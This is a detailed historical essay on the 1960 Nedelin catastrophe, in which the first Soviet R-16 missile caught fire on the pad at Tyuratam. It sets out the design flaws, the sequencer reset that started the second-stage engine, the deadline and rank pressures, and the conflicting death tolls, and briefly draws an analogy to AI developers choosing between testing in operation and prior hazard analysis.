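# Soviet missile testing, the 1960 Nedelin catastrophe and the lessons for AI developers in a race

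## The missile, the test range and two ways of finding faults

The Nedelin catastrophe was a fire and explosion at the Soviet missile range of Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, on 24 October 1960. A crew was preparing the first R-16, a new intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), for its first flight when it caught fire on the launch pad. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reproduces an official list showing that at least 74 people died. One of them was Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, after whom the accident is named. A second R-16 flew on 2 February 1961, and its engineers continued to find faults mainly through test flights, while the US Air Force was starting to require an analysis of hazards before launch. Anyone competing with a rival to build a dangerous machine has to choose between these two methods or combine them. Developers of advanced artificial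 intelligence (AI), who compete to release more capable systems, now face the same choice.

### Why the Soviet Union wanted a second ICBM

The Soviet Union already had an ICBM in 1960, the R-7, which first flew in May 1957 and put Sputnik into orbit that October. It weighed 280 tonnes when full and burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, a combination that gives a rocket good lifting power for its weight. But liquid oxygen boils at about minus 183 degrees Celsius, so it cannot be kept in a missile's tank for weeks and has to be loaded shortly before launch. According to *Challenge to Apollo*, a history of the Soviet space program (Siddiqi 2000), fuelling an R-7 took eight to ten hours at best, and if commanders cancelled the launch, the crew had to empty the missile on the pad within ten hours.

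Figures for the full preparation time vary widely, with some as high as almost twenty hours. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gives about ten hours from normal readiness, and adds that the missile could stay at its highest state of alert for only about one hour because of the oxygen. RussianSpaceWeb's *The R-7 intercontinental ballistic missile* lists a readiness time of two hours. The sources are probably counting from different starting points, such as a missile in its assembly building or already on the pad. Even two hours is too long if an enemy missile takes about half an hour to arrive.

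The R-7 had other drawbacks that made it a poor deterrent. Its launch complexes were too large to hide from reconnaissance aircraft, and so expensive that a Ministry of Defence proposal for about fifty pads shrank, in Siddiqi's account, to four. Its guidance depended on ground radio stations along the flight path. These problems mattered little for launching satellites, and descendants of the R-7 still fly.

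The alternative was a missile with storable propellants, which stay liquid at ordinary temperatures and can be kept in the missile's tanks. In August 1956, before the R-7 had flown, the Soviet leadership's Council of Defence decided to speed up work on ICBMs of this kind. The Council of Ministers approved exploratory work on the R-16 that December and asked for a first launch by June 1961. The launch attempt in October 1960 therefore came about eight months ahead of the original date.

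The choice of propellant also determined who would design the missile. Sergei Korolev, who had built the R-7, distrusted storable propellants and called them "the devil's venom". When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev asked him about them in May 1958, Korolev replied that nobody could build an ICBM that way and offered an improved oxygen missile, the R-9, instead. The next day Khrushchev asked Valentin Glushko, the leading designer of rocket engines, who disagreed and recommended Mikhail Yangel for the job. Korolev later changed his mind and asked for the storable missile as well, but Khrushchev cut him off. Siddiqi takes much of this from the recollections of Khrushchev and his son, so the account of the conversations is one-sided, but the outcome is not in doubt. Yangel got the R-16, and Korolev received approval for the R-9 in May 1959. Two Soviet design bureaus were now competing for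 the same military customer.

### The R-16 and its propellants

The R-16 was a two-stage missile about 30 metres long and 3 metres across. It weighed about 141 tonnes at launch, half as much as the R-7, and could carry a five- to six-megaton warhead some 11,000 kilometres. RussianSpaceWeb's *The R-16 intercontinental ballistic missile* singles out its military advantages: it could stay fuelled, it was compact enough to fit in an underground silo, and it steered itself without ground stations. The airframe was made of aluminium and magnesium alloy, with thin-walled tanks. Glushko's bureau supplied the main engines for both stages.

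Two features of this layout matter for safety. The second stage's engine sits directly above the first stage's tanks, and the missile carries out its program through electrical commands. A device called the sequencer (in Russian usage, the program current distributor) steps through a fixed series of positions, switching on the onboard systems one after another. In flight, this order makes the second stage start after the first has finished.

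The fuel was unsymmetrical dimethylhydrazine and the oxidizer was red fuming nitric acid. These propellants are hypergolic, meaning they ignite on contact with each other. This is convenient for an engine designer because the engine needs no ignition system, but it removes a layer of protection on the ground. Although kerosene that leaks near liquid oxygen is extremely dangerous, something still has to ignite it. Nitric acid and dimethylhydrazine ignite as soon as they touch, so every valve and seal that keeps them apart is a safety device.

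Nitric acid propellants also eat away at the seals in pumps and valves, according to The Space Review's *Unleashing hell*. The R-16's designers dealt with this by placing separation membranes in the propellant lines. These seals held the liquid in the tank until shortly before launch, when a small explosive charge broke them and let the propellant run down towards the engine. Once the membranes were broken, the missile could stand fuelled for no more than two days, according to RussianSpaceWeb. With the membranes intact it could stand longer, though hardly for the "long periods" given in some descriptions. The Space Review puts the limit at a few days, after which the crew had to drain the missile and send it back to the factory for rebuilding.

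So "storable" was a relative term. In ordinary service the early R-16s lay empty in hangars, and crews needed between one and three hours to roll one out, raise it, fuel it and prepare it for launch. That was still a large improvement on the R-7, and in a crisis the missiles could wait on alert for days. But once the membranes were broken, a missile could be launched only within a limited time, a constraint the R-7 had not had in the same form.

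The propellants are poisonous as well as corrosive. Red fuming nitric acid gives off nitrogen dioxide, a reddish-brown gas that burns the lungs, and dimethylhydrazine is toxic when inhaled or absorbed through the skin. The rule for American missile crews was to run if they saw the red cloud from an acid leak, which suggests that anyone without urgent work at a fuelled missile should have stayed well away from it.

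### The designers, the marshal and the State Commission

Several design bureaus worked on each Soviet missile. A bureau was a state organisation with its own engineers and usually a factory nearby, and its chief designer was responsible for either a whole missile or one of its main systems. Korolev's bureau was OKB-1, outside Moscow. Yangel had been Korolev's deputy before he took over OKB-586 in Dnepropetrovsk, in Ukraine. The engineer and memoirist Boris Chertok, quoted in Military Review's *P-9*, remarked that Yangel had not gone there "to improve Korolev's oxygen rockets". Yangel's bureau had already produced the R-12, a medium-range missile on storable propellants that entered service in March 1959, and was working on the larger R-14. The R-16 was its first intercontinental missile, and it ended Korolev's monopoly.

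Boris Konoplev, at OKB-692 in Kharkov, was the chief designer of the R-16's control system. This system was the hardest part to borrow from earlier missiles, since the R-16 had to navigate across continents with no help from the ground. By October 1960, it also had most of the missile's technical problems.

Nedelin was the customer. He was an artillery officer who had fought in Spain and commanded an army group's artillery in the Second World War, and from the late 1940s he worked on missile and nuclear weapons. In February 1956 he presided over the launch of a missile with a live nuclear warhead. He became the first commander-in-chief of the Strategic Rocket Forces when the government created that service in December 1959, and he remained a deputy minister of defence. His experience with missile tests makes it harder to attribute his later conduct to ignorance.

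Tyuratam, now known as Baikonur, was a military test range under Major General Konstantin Gerchik. Builders started work on its R-16 facilities in the second half of 1959. Site 41 had two launch pads with shared fuelling equipment, and crews assembled and checked the missile at nearby Site 42. Installation of the equipment finished around 17 October 1960, four days before the first missile rolled out to the pad.

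The Soviets formed a temporary State Commission for each new missile, made up of senior officials, officers and designers from the organisations involved. The commission ran the test program and decided when to launch. When the R-16 commission met on 3 October 1960, for example, it reviewed the results of the checks at Site 42, approved the list of people who would work on the launch, and set the launch for 23 October.

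Khrushchev personally signed the list of the commission's eighteen members, which RussianSpaceWeb prints in full. Nedelin was chairman. His three deputies were Lev Grishin, from the state committee that oversaw the defence industry; Yangel, who was also technical manager of the tests; and Gerchik. The other members included Glushko and Konoplev, as well as designers of the nuclear warhead and officials from the ministries and military departments that had ordered the missile or supervised the making of its parts. The arrangement had real merits. If a valve failed, the commission included people who could explain the failure and order a replacement. But none of the eighteen served as an independent inspector, with no stake in whether the missile flew. The chief of the range, who was responsible for safety on the pad, served under a chairman who was also his military superior.

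It is uncertain how long this commission had to prepare. Gerchik recalled that a government decree established it in February 1960, while another participant, General A. Matrenin, placed the decree in September. In *Preparations to launch the first R-7 ICBM*, an April 1957 report to the party leadership, Riabikov and Korolev (1957) wrote that the R-7's test commission had been preparing systematically since August 1956, about nine months before that missile's first flight. The R-16 commission had nearly as long by Gerchik's account but a few weeks by Matrenin's, for a missile with a new control system and propellants that made decisions harder to reverse.

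### Fly-fix-fly and prior hazard analysis

Fly-fix-fly means finding faults by operating a system, repairing what failed and operating it again. For example, someone mending a leaking garden hose turns on the water, tapes the hole where it sprays and turns the water on again to check for more leaks, without first calculating where the rubber might be weak.

Prior hazard analysis means working out how a system could cause harm before operating it, and changing the design or procedure to prevent that harm. Before a baby starts to crawl, for example, parents look for hazards such as stairs, sockets and bleach under the sink, then fit a gate and move the bleach. Waiting for the first accident would also give them reliable information about a hazard, but it would be monstrous to let a child get hurt to obtain it.

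A leaking hose does little harm, the leak is obvious at once, and tape fixes it, but a baby who swallows bleach may suffer damage that can't be undone. Fly-fix-fly is reasonable where failures do little harm, are easy to see and can be repaired, and it becomes less reasonable as any of these conditions weakens. According to O'Reilly's *The History of System Safety*, a chapter from an engineering handbook, the method worked best with low, slow aircraft and was inadequate for nuclear weapons and space travel, which had to be safe the first time.

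The R-7 shows that the method can work on a big rocket. On its third launch, in August 1957, the missile flew normally but the warhead broke up about ten kilometres above Kamchatka. In September the warhead section apparently collided with the rocket's core after separation, and also broke up. According to RussianSpaceWeb, no warhead reached the target area in one piece until March 1958. The engineers made further changes, and seven of the eight launches in the second test series succeeded. Conditions on re-entry were hard to reproduce on the ground, and an analyst at a desk might well have missed the collision. Each failure used up an expensive missile, but the wreckage came down far from the launch crew, and the engineers learned enough to correct the next missile.

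Crews could also remove an R-7 from the pad after it failed to launch. One missile failed three launch attempts in June 1957, so the crew took it down. They tried to launch it again the following March, aborted safely after the engines had lit, and shipped it back to the factory.

Prior hazard analysis also has weaknesses. It takes time and skilled people, it can only deal with dangers that somebody thinks of, and a long document may reassure its readers more than it should. The R-16 had a fair amount of ground testing. Engineers fired the propulsion units of both stages on a stand in August 1960 and checked the missile's systems for weeks before rollout to see whether each part did what it should. Hazard analysis differs from this testing because it examines what happens if a part does the right thing at the wrong moment.

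For a missile, the more sensible method can change within a day. With the R-16 in flight over empty country, a faulty command would destroy the missile but leave the engineers a recording to study. On the pad, with the tanks full and people working around the missile, the same command could kill them. An analyst would have started from an engine lighting on the ground and worked backwards through the valves, membranes, batteries and sequencer position, asking at each step what still kept the propellants apart.

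## How the R-16 caught fire on its launch pad

By the evening of 24 October 1960, the launch crew had removed every protection that kept the R-16's second-stage engine from starting on the ground. Most of these steps were ordinary, since a crew has to open the propellant lines and connect the batteries before any missile can fly. But the crew took them in an order that allowed a single electrical command to start the engine and set the missile on fire while people were still working around it.

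The Soviet government kept the accident secret for almost thirty years, so most witnesses gave their accounts long afterwards. Some papers from 1960 survive. According to Siddiqi, a chronicle of the missile forces published in Moscow in 1994 includes Yangel's first message to the Kremlin, a technical commission's preliminary report from the following day, and lists of the dead and injured. Boris Chertok described the accident in "Catastrophes", a chapter of his memoir *Rockets and People*, and recorded what some survivors had told him. *The Nedelin Catastrophe*, an article by Lorenzo von Matterhorn on a rocketry forum, quotes that chapter at length. Chertok worked for Yangel's rival, Korolev, which may have influenced his criticism of Yangel.

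The CIA also had signs of a long, unsuccessful attempt to launch an ICBM on 23 and 24 October, and of a possible explosion near the Aral Sea on the second day, according to The Space Review's *A mystery, wrapped in an enigma, surrounding an explosion*. The dates and outline are therefore well established, but much of the hour-by-hour detail comes from memory.

### From roll-out to the first faults

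The missile, numbered LD1-3T, had had problems since checks began at the range on 26 September. Specialists tested it from morning until late evening and factory workers modified it at night, according to a history on the website of the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute. Its author served at Baikonur from 1964, so he did not see the accident. On 20 October, after struggling with the new flight control system, the engineers declared the checks in the assembly building complete.

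The missile left the building at eight the next morning and was standing on the left-hand pad at Site 41 an hour later. RussianSpaceWeb describes the first checks as uneventful. On 23 October the crew loaded the compressed gases and more than 120 tonnes of propellant, with the launch set for 19:00. None of the crew had prepared an R-16 before. Korolev had trained his crews on a practice model, but Yangel decided he could do without one, according to Lorenzo von Matterhorn. The safety rules required everyone without an essential task to leave before fuelling, but about 150 people stayed, including Nedelin and Yangel.

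Around the end of fuelling, the crew noticed fuel dripping from the missile at 142 to 145 drops a minute. If these drops were the size of water drops, the missile was losing a little under half a litre an hour. The technical managers accepted the leak as long as someone contained it, and gave that job to men from a chemical unit.

The sources disagree about how much the leak mattered and when it began. Siddiqi calls it major and says it delayed the launch to the next day, whereas RussianSpaceWeb attributes the delay to electrical faults. In Lorenzo von Matterhorn's version, the crew found the leak only after a separation membrane had burst by mistake, and the fuel was escaping past the shaft seal of a turbopump, the pump that forces propellant into an engine. This order of events makes more mechanical sense, because an intact membrane would have kept the fuel from reaching the pump.

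The next step in the launch procedure was to open the membranes. The crew was supposed to start with the oxidizer lines of both stages, since acid alone was less likely to cause a fire, then check for leaks before opening the fuel lines. Each membrane worked only once, so nobody could test it beforehand, and no instrument showed whether it had burst. Engine specialists therefore climbed into the dark tail compartment of the first stage to listen for liquid running into the pipes. They wore no gas masks, because masks would have muffled the sound.

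At about 18:00 an operator sent the command to burst the second stage's oxidizer membrane. The men in the tail were listening for a sound from above when they heard a noise in their own compartment, followed by a bright flash beside one of the first-stage engines and a smell of burnt gunpowder. Using a hand lamp, they saw that the membrane on the first stage's fuel line had burst instead.

Soot led them to a second fault. Small explosive charges in the valves of one of the first stage's three engines had gone off without a command. These valves controlled the gas generator, a small burner whose exhaust drives the turbopump. The charges fired a few seconds after the membrane according to the Kyiv account, and several minutes after it according to RussianSpaceWeb.

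The engineers traced the burst membrane to the control panel, which came from Konoplev's bureau and had flaws in its design and manufacture. The charges had a different cause, which the engineers found late that evening. The insulation had melted off a bundle of wires in the A-120, and the bare metal was touching. The A-120 was the main current distributor, which supplied power to the first stage and was separate from the sequencer. Universe Magazine's *Black day at the Baikonur Cosmodrome* also blames the A-120.

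The accounts are consistent if a charge that had already fired left its circuit closed. Current would have kept flowing until the wires overheated, and the bare wires could then have carried current to the charges in the valves. Whatever the exact path, the crew had now seen the missile's electrical system send one command to the wrong stage and set off charges without any command.

### Repairs on a fuelled missile

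Once a membrane had burst, the fuelled missile could stand on the pad for only two more days, or 24 hours according to the Kyiv account. The State Commission held an emergency meeting. Cancelling the launch would have meant sending the missile back to the factory, and preparing a second one would have taken at least a month. According to RussianSpaceWeb, no procedure existed for draining an R-16 on the pad, but Lieutenant Colonel S. D. Titov, a department chief at the range, recommended doing so anyway. The technical managers proposed replacing the spent charges on the pad with the tanks still full. The commission, influenced as much by deadlines and rank as by engineering, agreed and moved the launch to 19:00 the next day.

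Because the wires had melted, the crew also had to replace the distributor, which made the job more dangerous. They would have to disconnect and reconnect the first stage's power supply while fuel stood in its open lines, and the commission accepted this risk too.

Siddiqi and Lorenzo von Matterhorn describe repairs that went on through the night. In the other two accounts, the managers halted work until morning. Perhaps some engineers spent the night looking for faults while others waited for daylight to fit the new parts. Nobody was sure whether the second-stage membrane, the one they had meant to open, had also burst. The men in the tail had been distracted by the noise beside them, so the propulsion engineers tried to find out by smell.

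Chertok thought the mistake was made earlier, when Yangel and the military inspectors cleared the missile for flight tests even though they knew that the membranes' opening mechanism was unreliable. Even allowing for the rivalry between the bureaus, he has a point. Replacing the mechanism in the assembly building, with the tanks empty, would have been far safer than working around it on the pad.

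### Two changes to the procedure

On the afternoon of 24 October, the commission heard why the wrong membrane had burst. By then the crew no longer trusted the control panel to open the rest, so engineers opened the second-stage membranes by hand, one at a time, using a battery they carried up the service ladder. One of them was Khachaturyan, a lead designer from Yangel's bureau, who survived and described the work. According to the Kyiv account, they did this about an hour before the fire.

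The other change concerned the sequencer, which the crew had left in its normal post-launch position after a series of tests. To prevent further out-of-sequence commands, the commission decided that the crew should return the control system's stepping motors to zero, their starting position, thirty minutes before launch.

By then, however, the missile's batteries would be live. The R-16 used ampoule batteries, which keep their electrolyte in a separate container until someone activates them. Under the launch schedule, the crew connected them at least an hour before launch. According to one explanation mentioned by RussianSpaceWeb, they were already live because the crew worried about how they would perform in the cold. According to the Kyiv account, when the commission chose the time for the reset, it overlooked both the batteries and the earlier removal of all the interlocks that prevented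 the second-stage engine from starting.

RussianSpaceWeb gives a different account of this part, in which the men in the command bunker discovered only after the batteries had come on that the sequencer was in the wrong position. It cites the memoirs of Khrushchev's son, in which a witness overhears someone ask whether to move the device to zero and someone else tell him to go ahead. This sounds like a correction made on the spot. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* also mentions a mistaken switch setting.

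But the fire broke out thirty minutes before the scheduled launch, the exact time the commission had set for the reset. The man in the bunker was probably asking for permission to carry out a planned step. If so, it's wrong to blame the fire on one careless operator. The program's senior engineers had discussed this operation a few hours earlier and failed to see what it would do.

Conditions on the pad made it hard to think carefully. The crew was running tests and launch preparations at the same time, and Konoplev was following the checks from a bus parked on the pad. Many people who had no work to do there had got in easily. According to one account, the only diagram of the missile's complex electrical system was a rough draft, and nobody could consult it because the engineer carrying it was not allowed onto the pad.

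### Why the reset started the engine

The sequencer worked rather like the dial on an old washing machine. As the dial turns, it touches a series of electrical contacts, each of which switches on part of the program, such as filling, washing or spinning. Turning the dial back to the start does nothing while the machine is unplugged, but if the machine is running, the dial may pass the "spin" contact on the way and set the drum turning. Many of these machines prevent this by making the user push the dial in, which cuts the power, before turning it.

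The R-16's crew had no such protection. As the sequencer moved from its post-launch position to zero, it passed the contact for a valve called VO-8, which used compressed gas to start the second-stage engine. In flight, a primary system would normally light the engine once the first stage had finished, and the sequencer would then repeat the command through this contact in case the first attempt had failed. The sequencer could pass the contact harmlessly when there was no power on board, but at 18:45 the batteries were live, so the valve opened.

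The Kyiv account describes VO-8 as the valve that pressurized the engine's starting tanks, which hold the propellant used to start it. With the second-stage membranes already open, only VO-8 kept the fuel and the acid out of the combustion chamber, where they would ignite on contact without a spark. The engine lit, and its exhaust burned through the first stage's oxidizer tank and then its fuel tank.

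Siddiqi attributes the fire to a control system that had no circuit to block spurious commands to the second stage. This seems to conflict with the Kyiv account, in which interlocks existed but the crew had already removed them. Both could be true if the interlocks were temporary protections for ground work, such as a disconnected battery, and the designers never built a permanent one into the wiring. Either way, the second-stage engine could receive a command to start while the first stage was still on the pad.

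In a fault tree, an AND gate would join these conditions, because the engine could start only if all of them held at once. The table also lists two losses that did not help ignite the engine. Losing the first-stage membrane shortened the time available, and keeping the crew at a distance from the missile would have saved lives.

| Barrier | When it was lost | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between people and the missile | From fuelling on 23 October | Nedelin, Yangel and many others ignored the rule to leave, and the leak and repairs kept more people at the pad |
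| First-stage fuel membrane | 23 October, about 18:00 | A faulty control panel burst it instead of a second-stage membrane |
| Sequencer at zero | 24 October, during tests | The crew left it in its post-launch position |
| Second-stage membranes | 24 October, about an hour before the fire | The engine could not run in flight until the crew opened them |
| Batteries disconnected | 24 October, by one hour before the planned launch | The launch schedule required it, and the crew may have worried about the cold |
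| A circuit to block a stray start command | Never built, according to Siddiqi | The designers of the control system did not include one |
| Valve VO-8 closed | 24 October, 18:45 | The sequencer passed its contact on the way to zero |

A crew has to open the membranes and connect the batteries before every launch, so people need to leave the pad as the countdown advances. But the crew could have returned the sequencer to zero before connecting the batteries, which would have taken a few minutes at most.

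### What the investigators found

A government commission under Leonid Brezhnev, then the Soviet head of state, reached the pad the next morning and had some good evidence to work with. During the fire General Matrenin, who was in charge in the control bunker, had shouted at his men not to touch the main panel, so that the switches would stay where they had been at ignition. The engines of both stages had also survived because they were made of heat-resistant steel.

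The commission's final report, as quoted by RussianSpaceWeb, gives the direct cause as "shortcomings in the design of the control system". These allowed VO-8 to open when it should have stayed shut, and no earlier test had revealed the problem. The commission added that the crew could have avoided the fire by returning the sequencer to zero before activating the onboard power supply.

These two statements lead to different repairs. A crew can easily change the order of the steps the same day, but this only works if every later crew remembers the order, even when they are tired and behind schedule. A blocking circuit takes longer to design and install, but it protects the crew even when they make a mistake. The commission recommended more tests of the control system and a review of the order of launch preparations.

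According to this finding, no part of the missile broke at 18:45. The batteries supplied power, the sequencer moved on the crew's command, and the valve opened when it received current. This probably explains why the tests had missed the danger. The tanks were empty in the assembly building, so if the valve opened at the wrong moment, the crew would have heard at most a click. The faults of 23 October were much easier to notice because they left soot and melted wires. They also drew the engineers' attention to broken parts, although working parts posed the greater danger.

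The commission also criticised the managers of the tests, concluding that they had been too confident in the missile's safety and had made decisions without thorough analysis. *The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster* (Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2015) puts more weight on these failings, treating the electrical malfunction as the trigger and cultural and political influences on safety management as the main causes. It reaches this view by interpreting interviews, earlier literature and a chronology of events, a method that can make the explanation plausible but can't measure how much each influence contributed. Still, the electrical fault alone can't account for the number of deaths, because on an empty pad the same command would have destroyed the missile and the launch pad but killed few people or none.

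### The people near the missile

Estimates of how many people were near the missile vary from about 150 to 250, partly because they refer to different times. An estimated 150 people stayed during the fuelling on 23 October. Siddiqi gives about 200 for the moment of ignition, while RussianSpaceWeb and Smithsonian Magazine give about 250. Lorenzo von Matterhorn divides the 250 into 100 people working on the missile and 150 spectators, which would mean that most of those in danger had no task there.

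The members of the State Commission could watch more safely from a wooden terrace at a control station 800 metres away. When another half-hour delay was announced, Nedelin went to the pad to find out what was happening, and some of his subordinates followed. Gerchik had a chair brought for Nedelin, who sat 15 to 20 metres from the missile.

Within seconds of the engine starting, a fireball up to 120 metres across covered the pad. It reached about 60 metres from the missile, three or four times the distance to Nedelin's chair. Burning propellant poured from the tanks onto the testers below. Others were high on the service platforms, some in safety harnesses, and had to choose between staying there and jumping into the fire. Siddiqi gives the temperature as around 3,000 degrees.

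Those who escaped the first flames still had to get off the pad. Fresh tar was melting under their feet, and a barbed-wire fence surrounded the site. Some jumped into wells that builders had dug around the launch complex and suffocated there in the poisonous fumes. The fence and wells would have mattered much less under the official rules, which assumed that almost everyone would have left by then.

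Survival was partly a matter of luck. Gerchik was right beside the missile, checking the leak, and lived despite severe burns. He believed a gust of wind had blown the flames away from him. Yangel was unhurt at first because he had gone for a cigarette a few minutes earlier, but he burned his hands when he ran back to help. Lev Grishin, one of Nedelin's deputies on the commission, had been standing next to him. Grishin jumped over a high railing, ran across the molten tar and dropped three and a half metres from a ramp, breaking both legs. He died in hospital eleven days later.

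The explosions lasted about 20 seconds and the fire about two hours. Before any professional rescue squad arrived, two lieutenants from the nearby control station gathered a team of 30 soldiers and began pulling out survivors. Rescuers had only sand to throw on people whose clothes were burning.

### How many people died

Four figures for the death toll are in common use: 74, 78, 92 and 126. The first comes from the list of 28 October 1960, signed by Major General G. Efimenko, who was standing in for the injured Gerchik. The Central Committee of the Communist Party kept the list in a secret archive until the 1990s. It names 57 servicemen, 37 of them officers, and 17 civilians as dead, and gives the number of injured as 49. Six of the civilians came from Yangel's bureau, and three, including Konoplev, from the bureau that had designed the control system.

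Efimenko signed the list four days after the fire, so it leaves out anyone who died of burns later. It may also omit some who died on the pad, since many bodies were unrecognizable. Searchers identified Konoplev by his height and Nedelin by the Gold Star medal on his uniform.

*День, когда не стартуют ракеты на Байконуре* ("The day when rockets do not launch at Baikonur"), a 2024 anniversary notice from the Russian Ministry of Emergency Situations, gives the next figure, 78, as the official death toll. That figure comes from a 1994 state commission report, which added four hospital deaths to the original 74.

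RussianSpaceWeb puts the death toll at 92. It adds 16 people who died of their injuries over the following months, which makes 90, and two soldiers whose bodies turned up outside the perimeter after Efimenko had submitted his list. The totals of 78 and 92 differ mainly because the first includes four hospital deaths and the second includes 16. RussianSpaceWeb's total consists of 74 servicemen and 18 civilians, one more civilian than on the original list. Grishin, whom that list counts among the injured, would account for the extra civilian.

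The highest of the four, 126, comes from Chertok. Siddiqi uses it in his main text but notes other estimates ranging from 92 to 165. It has no breakdown, so it is harder to check than the lower figures. Someone may have added the injured to the dead, since the 74 dead, the 49 injured and the two soldiers found later make 125. This is only a guess, and the Kyiv account lists the two groups separately, with 126 dead and more than 50 injured.

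The mass grave at Tyuratam does not settle the death toll either, because sources disagree about how many people it holds. The Kyiv account gives 54 soldiers, which fits the original list fairly well, since Nedelin's ashes went to the Kremlin wall and some families may have buried their dead at home. RussianSpaceWeb gives 84, which is more than its own total for servicemen. Lorenzo von Matterhorn claims that all but a handful of the 250 people at the pad died, a toll that is much too high by any of these counts.

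The best-supported death toll is 92, because that count starts from a list of names and explains each addition. The number of hospital deaths is its weakest part, and 74 is the safe minimum for the total.

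## Deadlines, rank and the cost of stopping a launch

The State Commission could have prevented these deaths by cancelling the launch on the evening of 23 October, after charges in the missile had fired without a command. Cancelling would have meant losing one missile and at least a month. The R-16 was about eight months ahead of the government's schedule, so the program had time for the delay. But Nedelin and Yangel, who had the most influence on the decision, wanted to fly before a national holiday, and nobody at the range had the rank to overrule them.

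### The pressure to fly before 7 November

In the autumn of 1960, days before the planned launch, Khrushchev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union was producing strategic rockets "like sausages from a machine". Siddiqi calls this clearly untrue of ICBMs. *Disaster at the Cosmodrome* (Oberg, 1990) says the Soviet Union only ever deployed four R-7s as weapons, while the United States was already deploying its own ICBM, the Atlas. According to the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute history, written by a Baikonur veteran, American missiles in Britain, Turkey and Italy could reach the whole European part of the Soviet Union, and the Pentagon's plans at the end of 1960 included 3,423 Soviet targets.

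Khrushchev's bluff about missile numbers could work only until the Americans could count the missiles, and their satellites were beginning to photograph Soviet launch sites. According to Oberg, one brought back blurred pictures of the R-16's burnt pad. Khrushchev therefore needed real missiles fairly soon, but a first test flight would not have given him any, since the R-16 entered service only in October 1961. Delaying that test from October to late November 1960 would not have made the Soviet Union less safe in the meantime.

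National security explains the general hurry, but the choice of 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution, had more to do with politics. According to Chertok, cited in Smithsonian Magazine, the engineers were ahead of schedule for a first launch in July 1961 when Nedelin decided to fly before the holiday. RussianSpaceWeb describes the flight as a present that Nedelin and Yangel hoped to give Khrushchev. In both accounts, the people running the program, not the Kremlin, chose the date.

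Sources differ on how willingly Yangel went along. *Nedelin Disaster*, an article on the website Aerospaceweb, reports that he agreed only reluctantly to deliver the missile to the range in September, with many technical problems unsolved. RussianSpaceWeb describes him as impatient to show Khrushchev what his bureau could do. He may have been both reluctant and impatient, and he had good reasons to hurry.

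In *Fighting Each Other* (2014), Siddiqi shows how much a successful test could do for a chief designer. After Korolev's R-5M missile carried a live nuclear warhead in February 1956, Khrushchev and other Soviet leaders visited his bureau. The state made him and five other chief designers Heroes of Socialist Labour, its highest civilian honour. According to Khrushchev's son, Korolev could telephone the Soviet leader directly from then on. Yangel, who was not among the six, had a chance to gain similar standing with the R-16 if it flew successfully before Korolev's new R-9 could win over the same customer.

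The rivalry may also have given the R-16 a worse control system. According to Lorenzo von Matterhorn, feuds among the rocket designers prevented Yangel from using Nikolai Pilyugin, who had designed most of the major Soviet guidance systems. Yangel instead used Konoplev, a brilliant but less systematic radio engineer, whose equipment was barely tested before it went into the missile and came with ambiguous instructions. This account draws on Chertok, who, like Pilyugin, was a long-standing colleague of Korolev, so loyalty may have biased his opinion of Konoplev. Still, the control system turned out to be the weakest part of the missile. If this account is right, competition added to the missile's faults as well as reducing the time engineers had to find them.

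Nedelin reported to Khrushchev on the preparations every day, according to the Kyiv history. Eyewitnesses cited by RussianSpaceWeb said that on 24 October, the day of the launch, he also received at least two calls from the Kremlin, possibly from Khrushchev himself, asking when the R-16 would fly. He must have found it unpleasant to report another delay, and a cancelled launch would have been much harder to report, even though a question about timing is not an order to take risks.

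Khrushchev behaved differently the following spring, when Korolev proposed launching the first cosmonaut in late April 1961 to coincide with the May Day celebrations. According to Siddiqi, Khrushchev refused and asked him to choose an earlier or later date, no doubt because he feared a catastrophe on a national holiday. Perhaps the R-16 fire had made him cautious. Or perhaps subordinates had always come up with the holiday launches, guessing what would please him, in which case Nedelin might have been able to drop the November date just by asking.

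### What a cancelled launch would have cost

Once drained, the R-16 would have had to go back to the factory, where workers would have taken the engines apart and replaced every seal. Preparing another missile would have taken at least a month, so the next attempt could not have come before 23 November, sixteen days after the anniversary. Repairing the missile on the pad left two weeks to spare before the anniversary. But even a late November flight would have been more than six months ahead of the original plan.

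Launch crews can usually pause a countdown instead of cancelling, find out what has gone wrong and resume when they are satisfied. But the burst membrane limited how long the fuelled missile could wait. The Kyiv account puts that limit at 24 hours, which would make the new launch time an hour too late. RussianSpaceWeb puts it at two days, which would have given the engineers another full day to study the wiring, though they did not plan to use it. Under either estimate, each hour of checking brought them closer to losing the missile, so taking care became harder to justify when they had the most reason to do it.

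According to some reports, Nedelin answered proposals to drain the missile by shouting that there would be no chance for such things in a nuclear war. He had a point, because a missile that has to go back to the factory after one burst seal is of limited use in a crisis, and he was the officer who would have to rely on it. But he was treating a test as if it had the stakes of a war. In a war, a failure to launch might leave an enemy base intact, but on 23 October it would have meant a month's delay.

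The same disagreement came up at Tyuratam in November 1966, when launch crews had to take a Soyuz spacecraft back to its assembly building with hydrogen peroxide and hydrazine in its tanks. Arkady Ostashev, whose brother Yevgeny had died in the R-16 fire, proposed draining the peroxide on the pad. Two other managers, Boris Dorofeev and Anatoly Kirillov, wanted to leave the propellant on board to save time, according to RussianSpaceWeb.

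### Who could have stopped the launch

The officers best placed to enforce the safety rules were Gerchik, the chief of the range, and Lieutenant Colonel Grigoryants, who ran the R-16 tests as head of the range's Second Test Directorate. Both served under Nedelin, who would also command the missile once it entered service, and according to RussianSpaceWeb neither felt able to enforce the rules in his presence. Grigoryants seems to have passed the pressure on. Shortly before the fire that killed Grigoryants on the pad, General Matrenin told the designer Khachaturyan that Grigoryants was pressing him hard and always rushing.

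Gerchik later said that his team had proposed draining the missile and removing it from the pad, but their superiors refused. In Lorenzo von Matterhorn's retelling of Chertok's account, the advice came from Titov, and nobody senior supported him. Nedelin ruled against him and reportedly added, "The nation is waiting for us!" NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age* gives a shorter version and attributes the suggestion to "workers".

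These could easily be three reports of one conversation, since Titov served at Gerchik's range. Gerchik also had a reason to show that he had tried to protect his men, and Chertok was reporting what others had told him. But the proposal is easy to believe, because the normal precaution was to repair an R-16 only when its tanks were empty. Titov, who had wanted to drain the missile, is on the official list of the injured, so he was probably still working near it.

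According to the Kyiv history, the technical managers proposed the repair on the pad, so Nedelin was accepting advice from Yangel's side rather than overruling his engineers. The two versions can both be true, because once a marshal has made it clear that he does not want to cancel a launch, the people under him are likely to propose ways to carry on.

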